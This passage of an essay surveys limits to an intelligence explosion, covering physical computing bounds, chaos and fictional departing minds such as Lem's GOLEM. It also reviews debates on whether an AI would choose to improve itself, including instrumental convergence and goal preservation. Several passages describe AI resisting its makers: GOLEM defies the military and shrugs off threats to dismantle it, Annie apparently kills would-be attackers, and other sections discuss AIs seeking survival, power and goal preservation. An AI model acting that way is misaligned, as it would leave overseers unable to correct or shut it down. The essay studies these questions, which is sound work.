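| 0 | People do the research | Exponential at human speed | One round a year, so capability grows 1.5-fold |
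| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter | Super-exponential | Rounds shrink from a year to a month |
| 2 | Rounds reach their minimum length | Exponential at machine speed | Twelve rounds a year, so capability grows 130-fold |
| 3 | Capability nears its ceiling | Levelling off | Each round adds less than the last |

In phase 1, a hyperbola might fit the data well and predict the next few results. It would fail once rounds stopped getting shorter, possibly long before capability neared its ceiling. Phase 2 would not last long either. At 50% a round, capability grows a millionfold in 34 rounds, which take less than three years if each lasts a month.

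The sequence depends on the ceiling being high enough. If the ceiling were only ten times the starting level, six rounds would reach it, and capability might level off while the rounds were still getting shorter, in which case phase 2 would never happen. Ord's version also assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly in phase 2.

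### What physics allows

The best-known physical limit on computing concerns forgetting. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information has a minimum cost in energy. As Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains, the laws of physics never truly destroy information. A computer that erases a bit has to push the information somewhere else, usually into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

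k_B × T × ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule therefore pays for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought converts this into a limit for AI chips by assuming that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. An ideal chip would then perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13, so efficiency could still improve roughly three-millionfold. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", and notes that the human brain runs on only about 20 watts.

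Landauer's limit also has an exception. Some operations, such as flipping a bit, erase nothing, because their input can be worked out from their output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of such reversible steps, so a reversible computer could in principle dissipate less energy than the limit.

Lloyd calculated a much higher bound, which also applies to reversible computers. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that used all its energy, mc², for computing could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not change the total. By comparison, a one-kilowatt chip with early-2025 efficiency performs about 10^16 arithmetic operations per second. Lloyd warns that engineers may never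 reach his limit. The limit rules out infinite computing power, but it is far too high to help predict when AI progress will slow.

### How many doublings remain

Forethought's estimates of the remaining room for growth are more useful for forecasting, though they come from what it calls a rough research note. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

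| What improves | Remaining improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A trillionfold | 40 |
| Chips of the present kind | 200-fold | 8 |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3-millionfold | 22 |
| Chip production, using solar energy that reaches the Earth | 300,000-fold | 18 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | 300-trillionfold | 48 |

The software figure is the least certain. In Forethought's estimate, the gap between GPT-6 and human learning accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten. The rest comes from guesses about how far an AI could surpass human learning, for example with better data or without the biological constraints on a brain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 20 to 53 doublings, from the point when AI can do all AI research.

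*From AGI to ASI* reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which is one doubling every 7.6 months. If software could still improve a trillionfold, or about forty doublings, it would reach that limit in about 25 years at a constant rate of growth. If AI made software research ten times as fast, it would take two and a half years.

Suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a ceiling, capability would become infinite after ten years. With the ceiling, it would complete its fortieth doubling about eight weeks before that date, if nothing slowed it down earlier. So a ceiling might rule out infinite capability but change only the last few weeks of growth.

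Progress would probably slow well before the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering the return to research by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency, until it reaches zero. Their central estimate for the starting value is 1.2, and progress speeds up only while the return is above 1. If there is room for 40 doublings, the return falls below 1 after about seven, when software is roughly 100 times as efficient as at the start. Each of the other 33 doublings would take longer than the one before.

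They acknowledge the real decline might look quite different. Overall, they give about a 60% chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. These figures assume that computing power stays constant and nobody pauses the work.

### What thinking cannot supply

More computing power does not replace observation. If two theories agree with every measurement so far, even the most intelligent possible mind needs a new measurement to choose between them. Some measurements are slow. To find out whether a drug given at 50 prevents dementia at 70, researchers have to wait twenty years, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. A superintelligence could choose better experiments, run many of them at once, and simulate some of them. But *From AGI to ASI*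 notes that nobody can simulate complex organisms or whole societies precisely enough to replace observing real ones.

This limit affects medicine more than it affects AI research, where most experiments run on computers and better hardware makes them faster. AI could therefore improve very quickly while the things people want from it, such as cures, take much longer.

Forecasting has a different limit, because in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow until they change the whole outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom is as large as a disk. A mind that measured the starting position a million times more precisely could predict only eight or nine more bounces, and quantum mechanics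 prevents it from knowing the ball's position and motion exactly.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaos limits how well some tasks can be done, so that even unlimited intelligence would do little better at them than humans. Some features of chaotic systems can still be predicted. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next summer, but they know roughly how warm the summer will be.

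The best reply is that a capable mind can often intervene in a chaotic system without having to predict it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that rapid vibration can hold it upright. A pinball player can likewise catch the ball with a flipper instead of predicting its next 12 bounces. Chaos therefore limits what a superintelligence could know about the distant future, without keeping its other abilities near the human level.

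### A high plateau

None of these limits is known to lie close to human intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* describes it as unlikely that AI would level off there, at least if large groups of AI systems working together count. In an illustration by Davidson and Houlden, a millionfold gain in effective compute could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. The conversion from compute to ability is one researcher's guess, and the gain uses only half the doublings in the trillionfold room for growth.

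A plateau at that height would rule out a singularity in the sense of infinite progress, but not Good's intelligence explosion, which only requires AI to far surpass human intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites two defenders of the idea, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum for an explosion at a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. A plateau would not rule out Vinge's prediction horizon either, because people might still be unable to understand what AI was doing even if it improved very little from one year to the next.

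## A mind that passes into another mode of existence

An intelligence explosion might end on a plateau, with minds far above the human level that no longer improve much. Several writers have imagined a different ending, in which the superior mind leaves behind its hardware, its makers or even the physical universe, and people can no longer reach it. This would change what the mind is rather than how much it can do, although popular accounts often present it as the last stage of growth.

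When a mind passes into another mode of existence, the material it runs on can change, for example from neurons to chips. Its organisation can change too, if it splits into copies or merges with other minds, and so can its aims or its contact with the rest of the world. Stories about departing minds usually combine several of these changes, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

### Lem's military philosopher

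The most detailed account comes from the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection of introductions to books that do not exist. One introduction, "Golem XIV", grew into a separate work consisting of a computer's lectures and comments by people who knew it. According to the Polish scholar Stanisław Bereś (2015), in *Potwór z Massachusetts*, the first version came out in 1973 and contained only the opening lecture, which is about humans. The computer's lecture about itself came later.

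In the story, the United States spends $276 billion on a series of computers meant to plan its wars. The designers know they cannot directly build a mind much greater than their own, so they try to build one just good enough to improve itself. A fictional introduction compares this level of ability to the critical mass of uranium, below which a chain reaction dies out. One of the computers, GOLEM XIV, reaches that level and rebuilds itself several times in secret. It then tells the military that it has no interest in American supremacy, and does not give way when they threaten to dismantle it.

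The Pentagon's last hope is a still more powerful machine nicknamed Honest Annie. After nine months of education, it stops responding to anyone. Both machines end up on permanent loan to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where GOLEM gives lectures and Annie remains silent.

GOLEM has no emotions and no interest in power. The only trait it shares with people is curiosity. It can imitate any personality, but says that having one would confine its intelligence to a narrow range of concerns. In *Lem at Amazon*, a short comment on his own book, Lem explains that writing the lecture convinced him that a brain can exist without a personality. This fits his earlier non-fiction. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Tom Brown, 2026) points out that Lem argued as early as 1964 that machine minds would emerge from something like evolution rather than from rules written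 by programmers, and that they might be profoundly alien to us.

GOLEM's clearest change is in its aims, which turn from strategy to philosophy. A witness in the story attributes this to intelligence itself, saying that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave". But the story also allows that the builders' method of giving the computer fixed values, such as loyalty to the president, may have failed. A much less intelligent machine could have disobeyed for the same reason.

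### Levels with barriers between them

In the lecture about itself, GOLEM argues that intelligence rises in stages separated by barriers. If someone could enlarge a human brain little by little, its IQ would climb to 200, 300 and 400, until it entered what GOLEM calls a "zone of silence". There the brain would be too large to keep working in the old way, but not yet able to work in a new one. If it emerged, it would be a different kind of mind, as far from the human kind as humans are from monkeys. It would then face more barriers above that level.

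Natural evolution cannot cross such a barrier, because every intermediate animal has to survive. GOLEM says that it crossed by dividing itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other. It could not know beforehand whether it would get through or get stuck, because a mind can describe itself only with the means of its own level, and planning the crossing takes the means of the next level up. GOLEM had prepared an emergency routine to revive it if it got stuck, but it now knows that the routine would have been useless and says it had "more luck than sense".

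Its predecessor, GOLEM XIII, took a different route through the same barrier, climbing higher at first but then falling apart. A mind can also cross one barrier in a form that makes the next impossible to cross. GOLEM compares this with insects, which include more species than all other animals combined but, in its view, can never get beyond the limits of an external skeleton.

If GOLEM is right, Good's argument fails at the step from one machine to the next. A machine might be a better designer than its makers and still be unable to design anything beyond a barrier. In Chalmers's terms, such a barrier is a structural obstacle. GOLEM supports the idea by analogy with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of mathematics above a certain strength contains true statements it cannot prove. The analogy is weak, because building something does not require a proof that it will work. Evolution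 produced human brains without understanding anything, and Lem himself suggested in 1964 that people could build intelligent "black boxes" without knowing how they worked.

Copying would make the barriers even less of an obstacle. GOLEM risks its only self in the crossing, but a program can keep a working copy while other copies attempt it. If each copy had an even chance of getting through, and their failures were independent, the chance of ten copies all failing would be one in 1,024. Copies would help less against GOLEM's other danger, a successful crossing that later leads to a dead end, because the dead end would not show up in time.

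GOLEM says a mind can also keep learning forever at its own level, without crossing to another. Humans could therefore "learn without limit, but only in a human way". They would gain knowledge, but their kind of thinking would change only if they crossed.

A mind also changes its material as it reaches higher levels. Honest Annie, one level above GOLEM, releases nuclear energy through its thoughts and no longer needs mains electricity. A mind at the twelfth level would need an ocean to cool it, and one at the eighteenth would melt the continents. So the growing mind moves into space, forms a ring around a star, and may eventually become as dense as a neutron star. One branch of this development ends with the mind collapsing into a black hole. GOLEM wonders whether such a mind might survive outside the universe and learn what nobody inside it can, but does not claim to know.

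### The final silence

A few hours after this lecture, at 2:10 in the morning, both machines start to use more electricity. GOLEM draws 90% of its permitted power for nine minutes. Then consumption stops, and neither machine responds again. Technicians who examine the hardware a month later find a worn contact and traces of radioactivity. Most experts think the machines damaged themselves so that no one could revive them.

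The afterword is by a scientist who had worked closely with GOLEM. He thinks the lecture was a farewell, and that the two machines had to leave because the Earth could not support further changes. He cannot say whether they went on "some cosmic journey" or failed during their ascent. Newspapers report a suicide, and television commentators explain the lecture as the ravings of a machine that was already breaking down. The scientist rejects both explanations but cannot disprove them.

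A mind that had advanced beyond contact would look from outside much like one that had broken down, so silence is poor evidence of superiority. Annie's actions, such as running without outside power, are better evidence of its level. In a more disturbing example from the afterword, a terrorist group tries repeatedly to blow up the two machines, and its failures become more serious each time, from a jammed brake to an explosion that kills four of its members. The scientist suspects that Annie caused these accidents with about as much thought as a person gives to swatting flies. If so, Annie still had power over people after it stopped talking to them.

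*How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended the story for its picture of how an artificial general intelligence is likely to behave. Lem himself held milder versions of many of GOLEM's views, but he wrote that readers should take its parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek".

### Other minds that leave

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an artificial intelligence sold as a computer operating system. She develops quickly, and near the end she admits she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. She and the other operating systems have also written an upgrade that lets them "move past matter as our processing platform". Soon afterwards they all leave. Samantha compares her life with the man to a book she loves but now reads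 so slowly that the spaces between the words seem almost endless.

The film suggests that Samantha's growing speed and number of relationships pull her away from human life, but that her departure depends on the upgrade, which is never explained. Without the upgrade, she would still be a very fast mind running on somebody's computers and holding thousands of conversations.

In the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, whole civilisations can "Sublime", leaving ordinary space for a realm in higher dimensions where life is apparently far richer. Hardly anyone returns. Advanced technology makes Subliming possible, but people still have to choose it, and in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) an entire people prepares to go on an agreed date. The Culture, a society run largely by superintelligent machines called Minds, is advanced enough to go but prefers to stay, because it enjoys its life and wants to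 help others. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a "perfect" AI, built with no trace of its makers' culture, always Sublimes at once. The Minds could leave too, but they stay mostly because of their values.

In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), published a year before his essay on the singularity, the laws of nature limit thought near the centre of the galaxy and allow more of it farther out. Minds can grow into godlike "Powers" in the Transcend, a region beyond the outermost civilisations. Most Powers lose touch with lesser beings within about ten years, and nobody knows whether they die or move on to something else. The plot is about an exception called the Blight, which human researchers wake by accident. It comes back down from the Transcend and enslaves whole civilisations.

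| Account | Material | Organisation | Aims | Contact | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLEM and Annie | Changes at higher levels | One part rebuilds the other | From war to knowledge | Ends in silence | Crossing a barrier |
| *Her* | Matter gives way to something unexplained | One mind holds thousands of conversations | Human love is no longer enough | Ends for everyone at once | An upgrade |
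| Banks | Moves to higher dimensions | Whole societies usually go together | Depend on the society | Almost always ends | A choice |
| Vinge's Powers | Not the main change | Can absorb or control other minds | Mostly beyond understanding | Usually fades, with dangerous exceptions | Moving to the Transcend |

These stories are useful as thought experiments because each one needs a cause for the mind's departure, and growth alone is never quite enough. They aren't evidence about real machines, since a writer can invent any barrier or higher dimension.

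### Smart's transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart presents departure as a scientific conjecture, whose main formulation dates from 2012. *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”* (Messerly, 2016) describes it as a universal process that leads every sufficiently advanced civilisation into "inner space". By this Smart means ever smaller, denser and more efficient ways of using space, time, energy and matter. In his account, the process ends in something like a black hole.

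Smart wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere even though there seem to be many places where it could arise. According to Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI*, the hypothesis assumes that life has appeared at a steady average rate and accepts that there are no civilisations we can currently talk to. It proposes that advanced civilisations turned inwards rather than destroying themselves. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart adds a reason to want this. A few astrophysicists have speculated that such domains might connect all the civilisations that had entered them, and Smart supposes that the civilisations could then compare what they had learned. He also expects their inner life to become richer, with more capacity for simulation, feeling and consciousness.

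A compact mind can coordinate its parts much faster than one the size of a planet, because signals have less distance to travel. Light takes about 42 thousandths of a second to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, but only a third of a billionth of a second to cross ten centimetres. But compressing a computer doesn't raise Lloyd's limit on its operations per second, which depends on how much energy it contains. A civilisation that wanted more computation would therefore still benefit from gathering more energy and matter.

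A black hole has another drawback, because time runs more slowly near it. If the mind stayed at a distance from the centre 1% greater than the horizon's radius, ten years would pass in the outside world for every year it experienced. This would let it see further into the universe's future, but a rival far from the hole would have ten times as long to think. Once inside the horizon, the mind could not send a message or an object back out.

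The trend Smart relies on is also less clear than it looks, because miniaturisation has so far gone together with outward expansion. Engineers have made transistors smaller for decades, but companies have used them to build larger data centres that consume more electricity.

Smart's hypothesis makes predictions that could be tested. The visible signs of inhabited planets should disappear as their civilisations turn inwards, and older civilisations should have left a ring in the inner galaxy where planets with signs of life are unusually rare. To check this, astronomers would first have to find a large number of inhabited planets. Even a clear ring would not confirm the hypothesis, because exploding stars are more common towards the centre of the galaxy and might have prevented life from arising there. The hypothesis is still a guess about the distant future of every civilisation, based only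 on ours, which has not yet reached that stage.

### Four changes and three kinds of growth

Each of the four changes can happen without any growth along a scale of ability, and ability can grow without any of them.

| What might change | A change without growth | Growth without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A company moves a model to another maker's chips and gets the same answers | A better algorithm makes a model more capable on the same chips |
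| Organisation | Two copies share a job that one used to do alone | A single program runs on a faster processor |
| Aims | A programmer reverses a chess program's goal, so that it plays just as skilfully to lose | A chess program improves from beginner to champion and still plays to win |
| Contact | An engineer disconnects a system from the internet | A system improves every month and keeps answering its users |

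The examples in the middle column are deliberately ordinary, because a change of mode need not be grand. They also show that words such as "transcend" combine two ideas, being different and being better.

Whether growth tends to bring such changes depends on the kind of growth. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superior mind. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and thinks vastly better.

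Speed alone doesn't change a mind's organisation or aims, but it can make contact with humans much harder. GOLEM can put its thoughts into words up to 400,000 times as fast as a human. To a mind that experienced time at that rate, a one-hour meeting would seem to last about 46 years, and a ten-second question about 46 days. Samantha complains of this when she talks about the spaces between the words. Such a mind could still stay in contact, though. GOLEM composes an hour's speech in a few seconds, stores it for slow delivery, and does something else in the meantime.

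Collective growth is closest to a change in mode of existence, since new organisation often produces the improvement. But a company with 10,000 employees is not a different kind of being from one with ten. The change would be greater if the members shared memories, or merged and separated so often that nobody could say how many minds there were. Minds of ordinary ability could also do this without becoming more intelligent.

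In *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, Karolina Owczarek (2019) reads Lem's book as an example of the technological singularity and places GOLEM in Bostrom's category of quality superintelligence. She rightly qualifies this with "in a certain sense", because the category describes how well a mind thinks and does not require it to give up its personality, change its aims or leave. Owczarek also doubts Lem's picture of intelligence held captive by the body, since some of our mental abilities work only through a body. If she is right, a mind that gave up its body might lose some abilities along with its limits.

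### Whether enough growth forces a change

One argument that a self-improving mind would pass into another mode of existence is that steady increases in nature often produce new kinds of behaviour. The best-known statement of this idea is the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. As systems get larger and more complex, they show new properties that require new concepts.

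One of Anderson's examples was ammonia. In this small molecule, the nitrogen atom flips from one side of the three hydrogen atoms to the other tens of billions of times a second, so an isolated molecule has no fixed direction. Larger molecules, such as sugars, are too big to invert this way, so they remain either left-handed or right-handed. Both kinds obey the laws of quantum mechanics, but the size of the molecule determines whether handedness lasts.

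Phase transitions, such as freezing and boiling, are more familiar cases. Heating water from 20 to 90°C only makes it hotter. At 100°C and normal pressure, more heat turns it into steam, which takes up about 1,600 times as much space. "Phase transition" is also one of Sandberg's nine meanings of the singularity, and GOLEM uses the same image when it describes humanity as being at a boundary between phases.

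An example from mathematics is closer to the organisation of minds. When pairs of computers in a very large collection are linked at random, the network consists of small separate groups as long as each computer has fewer than one link on average. Once the average exceeds one, a single group appears that contains a noticeable share of all the computers, and it then grows quickly.

| Average links per computer | Share of all computers in the largest group |
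|---|---|
| 0.9 | Close to zero |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

Here a small increase in the number of links changes how the whole is organised. Growing minds could plausibly cross thresholds too, for example if groups of AI systems became so closely connected that they worked as one.

But this argument does not establish that a growing mind would change its mode of existence. Anderson showed that new properties can appear as systems grow, not that every kind of growth produces them, and most temperature changes do not melt or boil anything. For water and random networks, scientists know which quantity matters and where the threshold lies. Nobody has found such a quantity for minds or shown that there is a barrier just above the human level. Even if there were a threshold, we could not infer from it which of the four changes to expect. Boiling water drifts away from an open pot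 but stays inside a sealed container, and a mind might likewise become a new kind of thing while remaining in the same data centre.

Some apparent thresholds also come from the way people measure performance. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a system passes only if it gets every step right. Its accuracy on single steps could improve steadily while its results on the whole task seemed to jump.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
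|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who saw only the second column might conclude that a new ability had suddenly appeared. When water boils, its density, how easily it flows and how it absorbs heat all change at the same temperature. If a mind had crossed a similar threshold, several independent measurements should also change together, so a sudden rise in one test score is much weaker evidence.

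The comparison between humans and other animals raises the same problem. The difference looks like a jump partly because the intermediate species have died out. People can do mathematics and chimpanzees cannot, but a full line of ancestors might show language, memory and planning improving by small steps. Even if GOLEM is right that the distance is vast, it may be wrong that nothing could cross it gradually.

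### What a departed mind would still need

A mind that left human society would still have to run on something. Every known way of storing and processing information uses physical systems, and *Her* gives no reason to think that software could do without them. Honest Annie's solution is only partial. A machine that used one megawatt and got all of it by fusing hydrogen into helium would need about 50 grams of hydrogen a year. It would not need an outside electricity supply, but it would still need matter and would have to get rid of a megawatt of heat.

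This limits how completely a mind could withdraw. If it kept growing on Earth, it would eventually compete with people for land, energy and cooling, even if it never spoke to them again. In space it would have more room, but its waste heat would be detectable in principle. Even the mind in GOLEM's lecture that is as dense as a neutron star and smaller than the Moon gives off infrared light. A mind that entered a black hole, or some realm unknown to physics, might escape these limits, but no one has shown that it could keep thinking there.

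Smart's explanation of the Fermi paradox also requires almost every advanced civilisation to leave by turning inwards, because a single one that kept expanding might fill the galaxy with its probes. If a thousand civilisations decided independently, and each had a 99% chance of leaving, the chance that all of them would leave would be about one in 23,000. Smart avoids this result by supposing that a common law of development drives them all, so their decisions are not independent. His conclusion therefore depends on a law that cannot be established from the one civilisation we know of.

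The same question arises for machines on Earth. Copies of one AI might all leave, as the operating systems do in *Her*, because they would tend to reason alike. But the company that made them could restart an earlier version if it had saved one, and other companies would have systems with different training. People could also go on building new minds unless the departing ones prevented it. In fiction, some superior minds stay or return. Lem's GOLEM remains for years after Annie falls silent, the Minds of Banks's Culture prefer their present life, and Vinge's Blight comes back to conquer.

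### Growth without leaving, and leaving without growth

An AI system could far surpass humanity by improving itself and still run on ordinary chips, keep its original goals and answer people's questions. That would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense without a change in the system's mode of existence, whatever the shape of its growth curve.

A mind could also pass into another mode of existence while staying at the human level of intelligence. Suppose engineers copy a person's mind into a computer, and the copy thinks at the normal speed and is no cleverer than the original. It moves into a simulated world, edits its own desires and refuses all further messages. The copy may have become something the original would not recognise, but it has not become more intelligent or built a better successor, so even a thousand people doing the same would not bring an intelligence explosion any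 closer.

Both events could also happen without one causing the other. GOLEM grows and then chooses to stop, saying that its present state is "the result of a decision, and not of necessity". Banks's civilisations may reach the height of their technology long before they Sublime, if they ever do. Someone who forecasts that AI will improve quickly therefore needs a further argument to conclude anything about departure, including an account of why a superintelligent mind would want to leave.

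A departure might even prevent a singularity in the sense of a lasting break in human history. In Lem's afterword, people carry on much as before once GOLEM has gone. The films and best-sellers about it soon fade, scientists return to other work, and hardly anybody visits the building where the machine lies.

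## Whether a superintelligent AI would choose to keep improving itself

Lem's GOLEM decides to stop growing. Chalmers counted disinclination among the obstacles to a singularity, because an AI might be able to build a better AI but not want to. Popular accounts rarely consider this possibility, and assume that a machine able to improve itself will do so for as long as it can.

The arguments below about what an AI "wants" depend only on how it acts, not on whether it has feelings. The legal scholar Salib (2024) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a system that makes complex plans to reach a goal will act as if it had reasons and fears.

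### Why most goals seem to favour improvement

The classic argument that an AI would choose to improve itself comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). An AI that improves its own software benefits in every later decision, so even a small improvement can be worth a great deal. Omohundro concluded that AIs would be "highly motivated" to discover and make such improvements, but he warned that many possible changes would be bad for the system by its own standards.

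In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made this part of a more general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means are useful for so many ends that intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever they ultimately want. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Greater intelligence, for example, would help an AI whether it wanted to calculate digits of pi or cure malaria. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so people cannot count on a superintelligence becoming modest or contented as its intelligence increases.

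The argument is still popular. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that "if AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

Bostrom's own version has more exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, and becoming more intelligent may take more time or computing power than it is worth. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom thought an AI would have the strongest reason to improve itself if it had nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the whole future.

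### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the most careful criticism in *Instrumental Divergence*. Its central point is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to redesign its mind first, because that would delay the milk.

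Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns a random value to each possible outcome, to represent complete ignorance of what Sia wants. If Sia faces a single choice between improving itself and not, and we know nothing else about the options, it is equally likely to prefer either.

With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

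- **Leaving less to chance.** An option with one certain outcome may be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, while an option that could lead to many outcomes tends to average out. The more certain option is therefore more often the best of several. This counts against self-improvement, because Sia cannot easily foresee what a more intelligent version of itself would do.
- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and end up with a third. If the three values come independently from the same distribution, the third is the best only one time in three, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three.
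- **Having more choices later.** If someone offers Sia ten different prizes, one a day, and it can take only one, the first is its favourite only a tenth of the time. Usually it waits.

Greater intelligence would probably give Sia more choices later, so the last bias may favour improvement while the first opposes it. Which is stronger depends on the situation, and Gallow finds no general tendency to seek improvement.

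In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including results it can only make more likely. If an improvement helps Sia get more information from its evidence and has no drawbacks, Sia can still do whatever it would have done before, so it cannot expect to do worse by improving. If the improvement widens Sia's range of possible results in every direction, Sia will choose it whatever its goals, as long as it prefers some outcomes to others.

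This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is no more useful than any other arbitrary possession. But real improvements involve trade-offs, and Tarsney acknowledges that few real choices widen an agent's options in every direction. His proofs also require the agent to be certain that its goals will not change. That assumption is reasonable when an AI is deciding whether to gather more data, but much less so when it is deciding whether to rebuild its own mind.

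Companies also do not choose an AI's goals at random. They train AI for long and difficult work, where intelligence helps much more than it does with fetching milk, so real systems may have more reason to improve themselves than Sia does. But training can also give them scruples. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI might likewise recognise that more intelligence would help it achieve its goals, and still not improve itself without permission.

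### An AI's own alignment problem

Two items on Bostrom's list, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's present goals, can conflict because greater intelligence might change an AI's goals. The economist Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models this conflict in an AI that wants only to make paperclips. In the model, the AI may refuse to develop something more powerful, because it would have as much trouble controlling its creation as people have controlling AI. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the AI cannot solve this control problem.

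Salib tries to avoid those assumptions. If people reward an AI during training for making paperclips, and it always makes them by bending wire, it may come to value bending wire for its own sake. If it then trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a failure that was using up all the wire.

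Researchers have seen this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, in simple systems. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. Thorstad replies that modern language models, trained on almost every area of human knowledge, are much less likely to make such crude mistakes. Even if he is right, a careful AI would also worry about small changes in its goals, because its successor would be more powerful.

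An AI might try several ways around the problem. It could copy its goals directly into the successor, but in today's systems those goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. It could instead edit itself and plan to undo any change that went wrong. Salib answers that the changed AI would want to protect its new goals, so it would not undo the change. It could also make exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. But if its goal is that *it* should bend as much wire as possible, the copies would compete with it.

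Salib accepts that faster hardware is less likely than retraining to change an AI's goals, though he thinks running much faster might still change its priorities. He also expects that an AI would have to do a lot of conspicuous work to get such hardware, perhaps even build a chip factory. An AI inside a technology company would not have to do this, because the company buys new chips anyway. Fear of changed goals is therefore a better reason to avoid retraining than to avoid running faster or in more copies, and these safer options could still make an AI much more capable.

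### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, understanding the danger of doing so, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. An AI that can improve itself before it understands the danger will keep doing so until it understands the danger, and one that can already pass on its goals reliably has no reason to stop.

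Salib thinks AIs will be able to understand the danger before they can improve themselves, and to improve themselves before they can solve alignment. Most people can follow the argument that a more powerful machine might turn against its maker, but only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, if the AIs get to decide, progress will level off for a time at around human level while they work on alignment.

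So far, the abilities seem to be arriving in the order Salib expected. In 2024 he found that GPT-4 could readily explain why one AI might fear another, although it was not yet very good at AI research. Models now do a growing share of that research, and they have not held back, even though alignment remains unsolved. METR's assessment of Anthropic found faster progress rather than a plateau. This shows that being able to explain the danger does not by itself make a model stop working on its successors, just as it has not stopped people from building more powerful AI. It does not refute the prediction, which concerns human-level AIs that can act on their own wishes.

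Another objection is that a rational AI might not care about keeping its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent is irrational if it fails to pursue a goal it has, but not if it abandons the goal, because it then no longer has it. This is a fair point about rationality in general, but an AI deciding whether to build a successor still has its present goals. If it compares the likely results by those goals, a successor with different ones will usually look bad. Not every agent decides this way, and Bostrom mentions people who choose to have a child even though they know parenthood will change what they care about.

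### When the risk is worth taking

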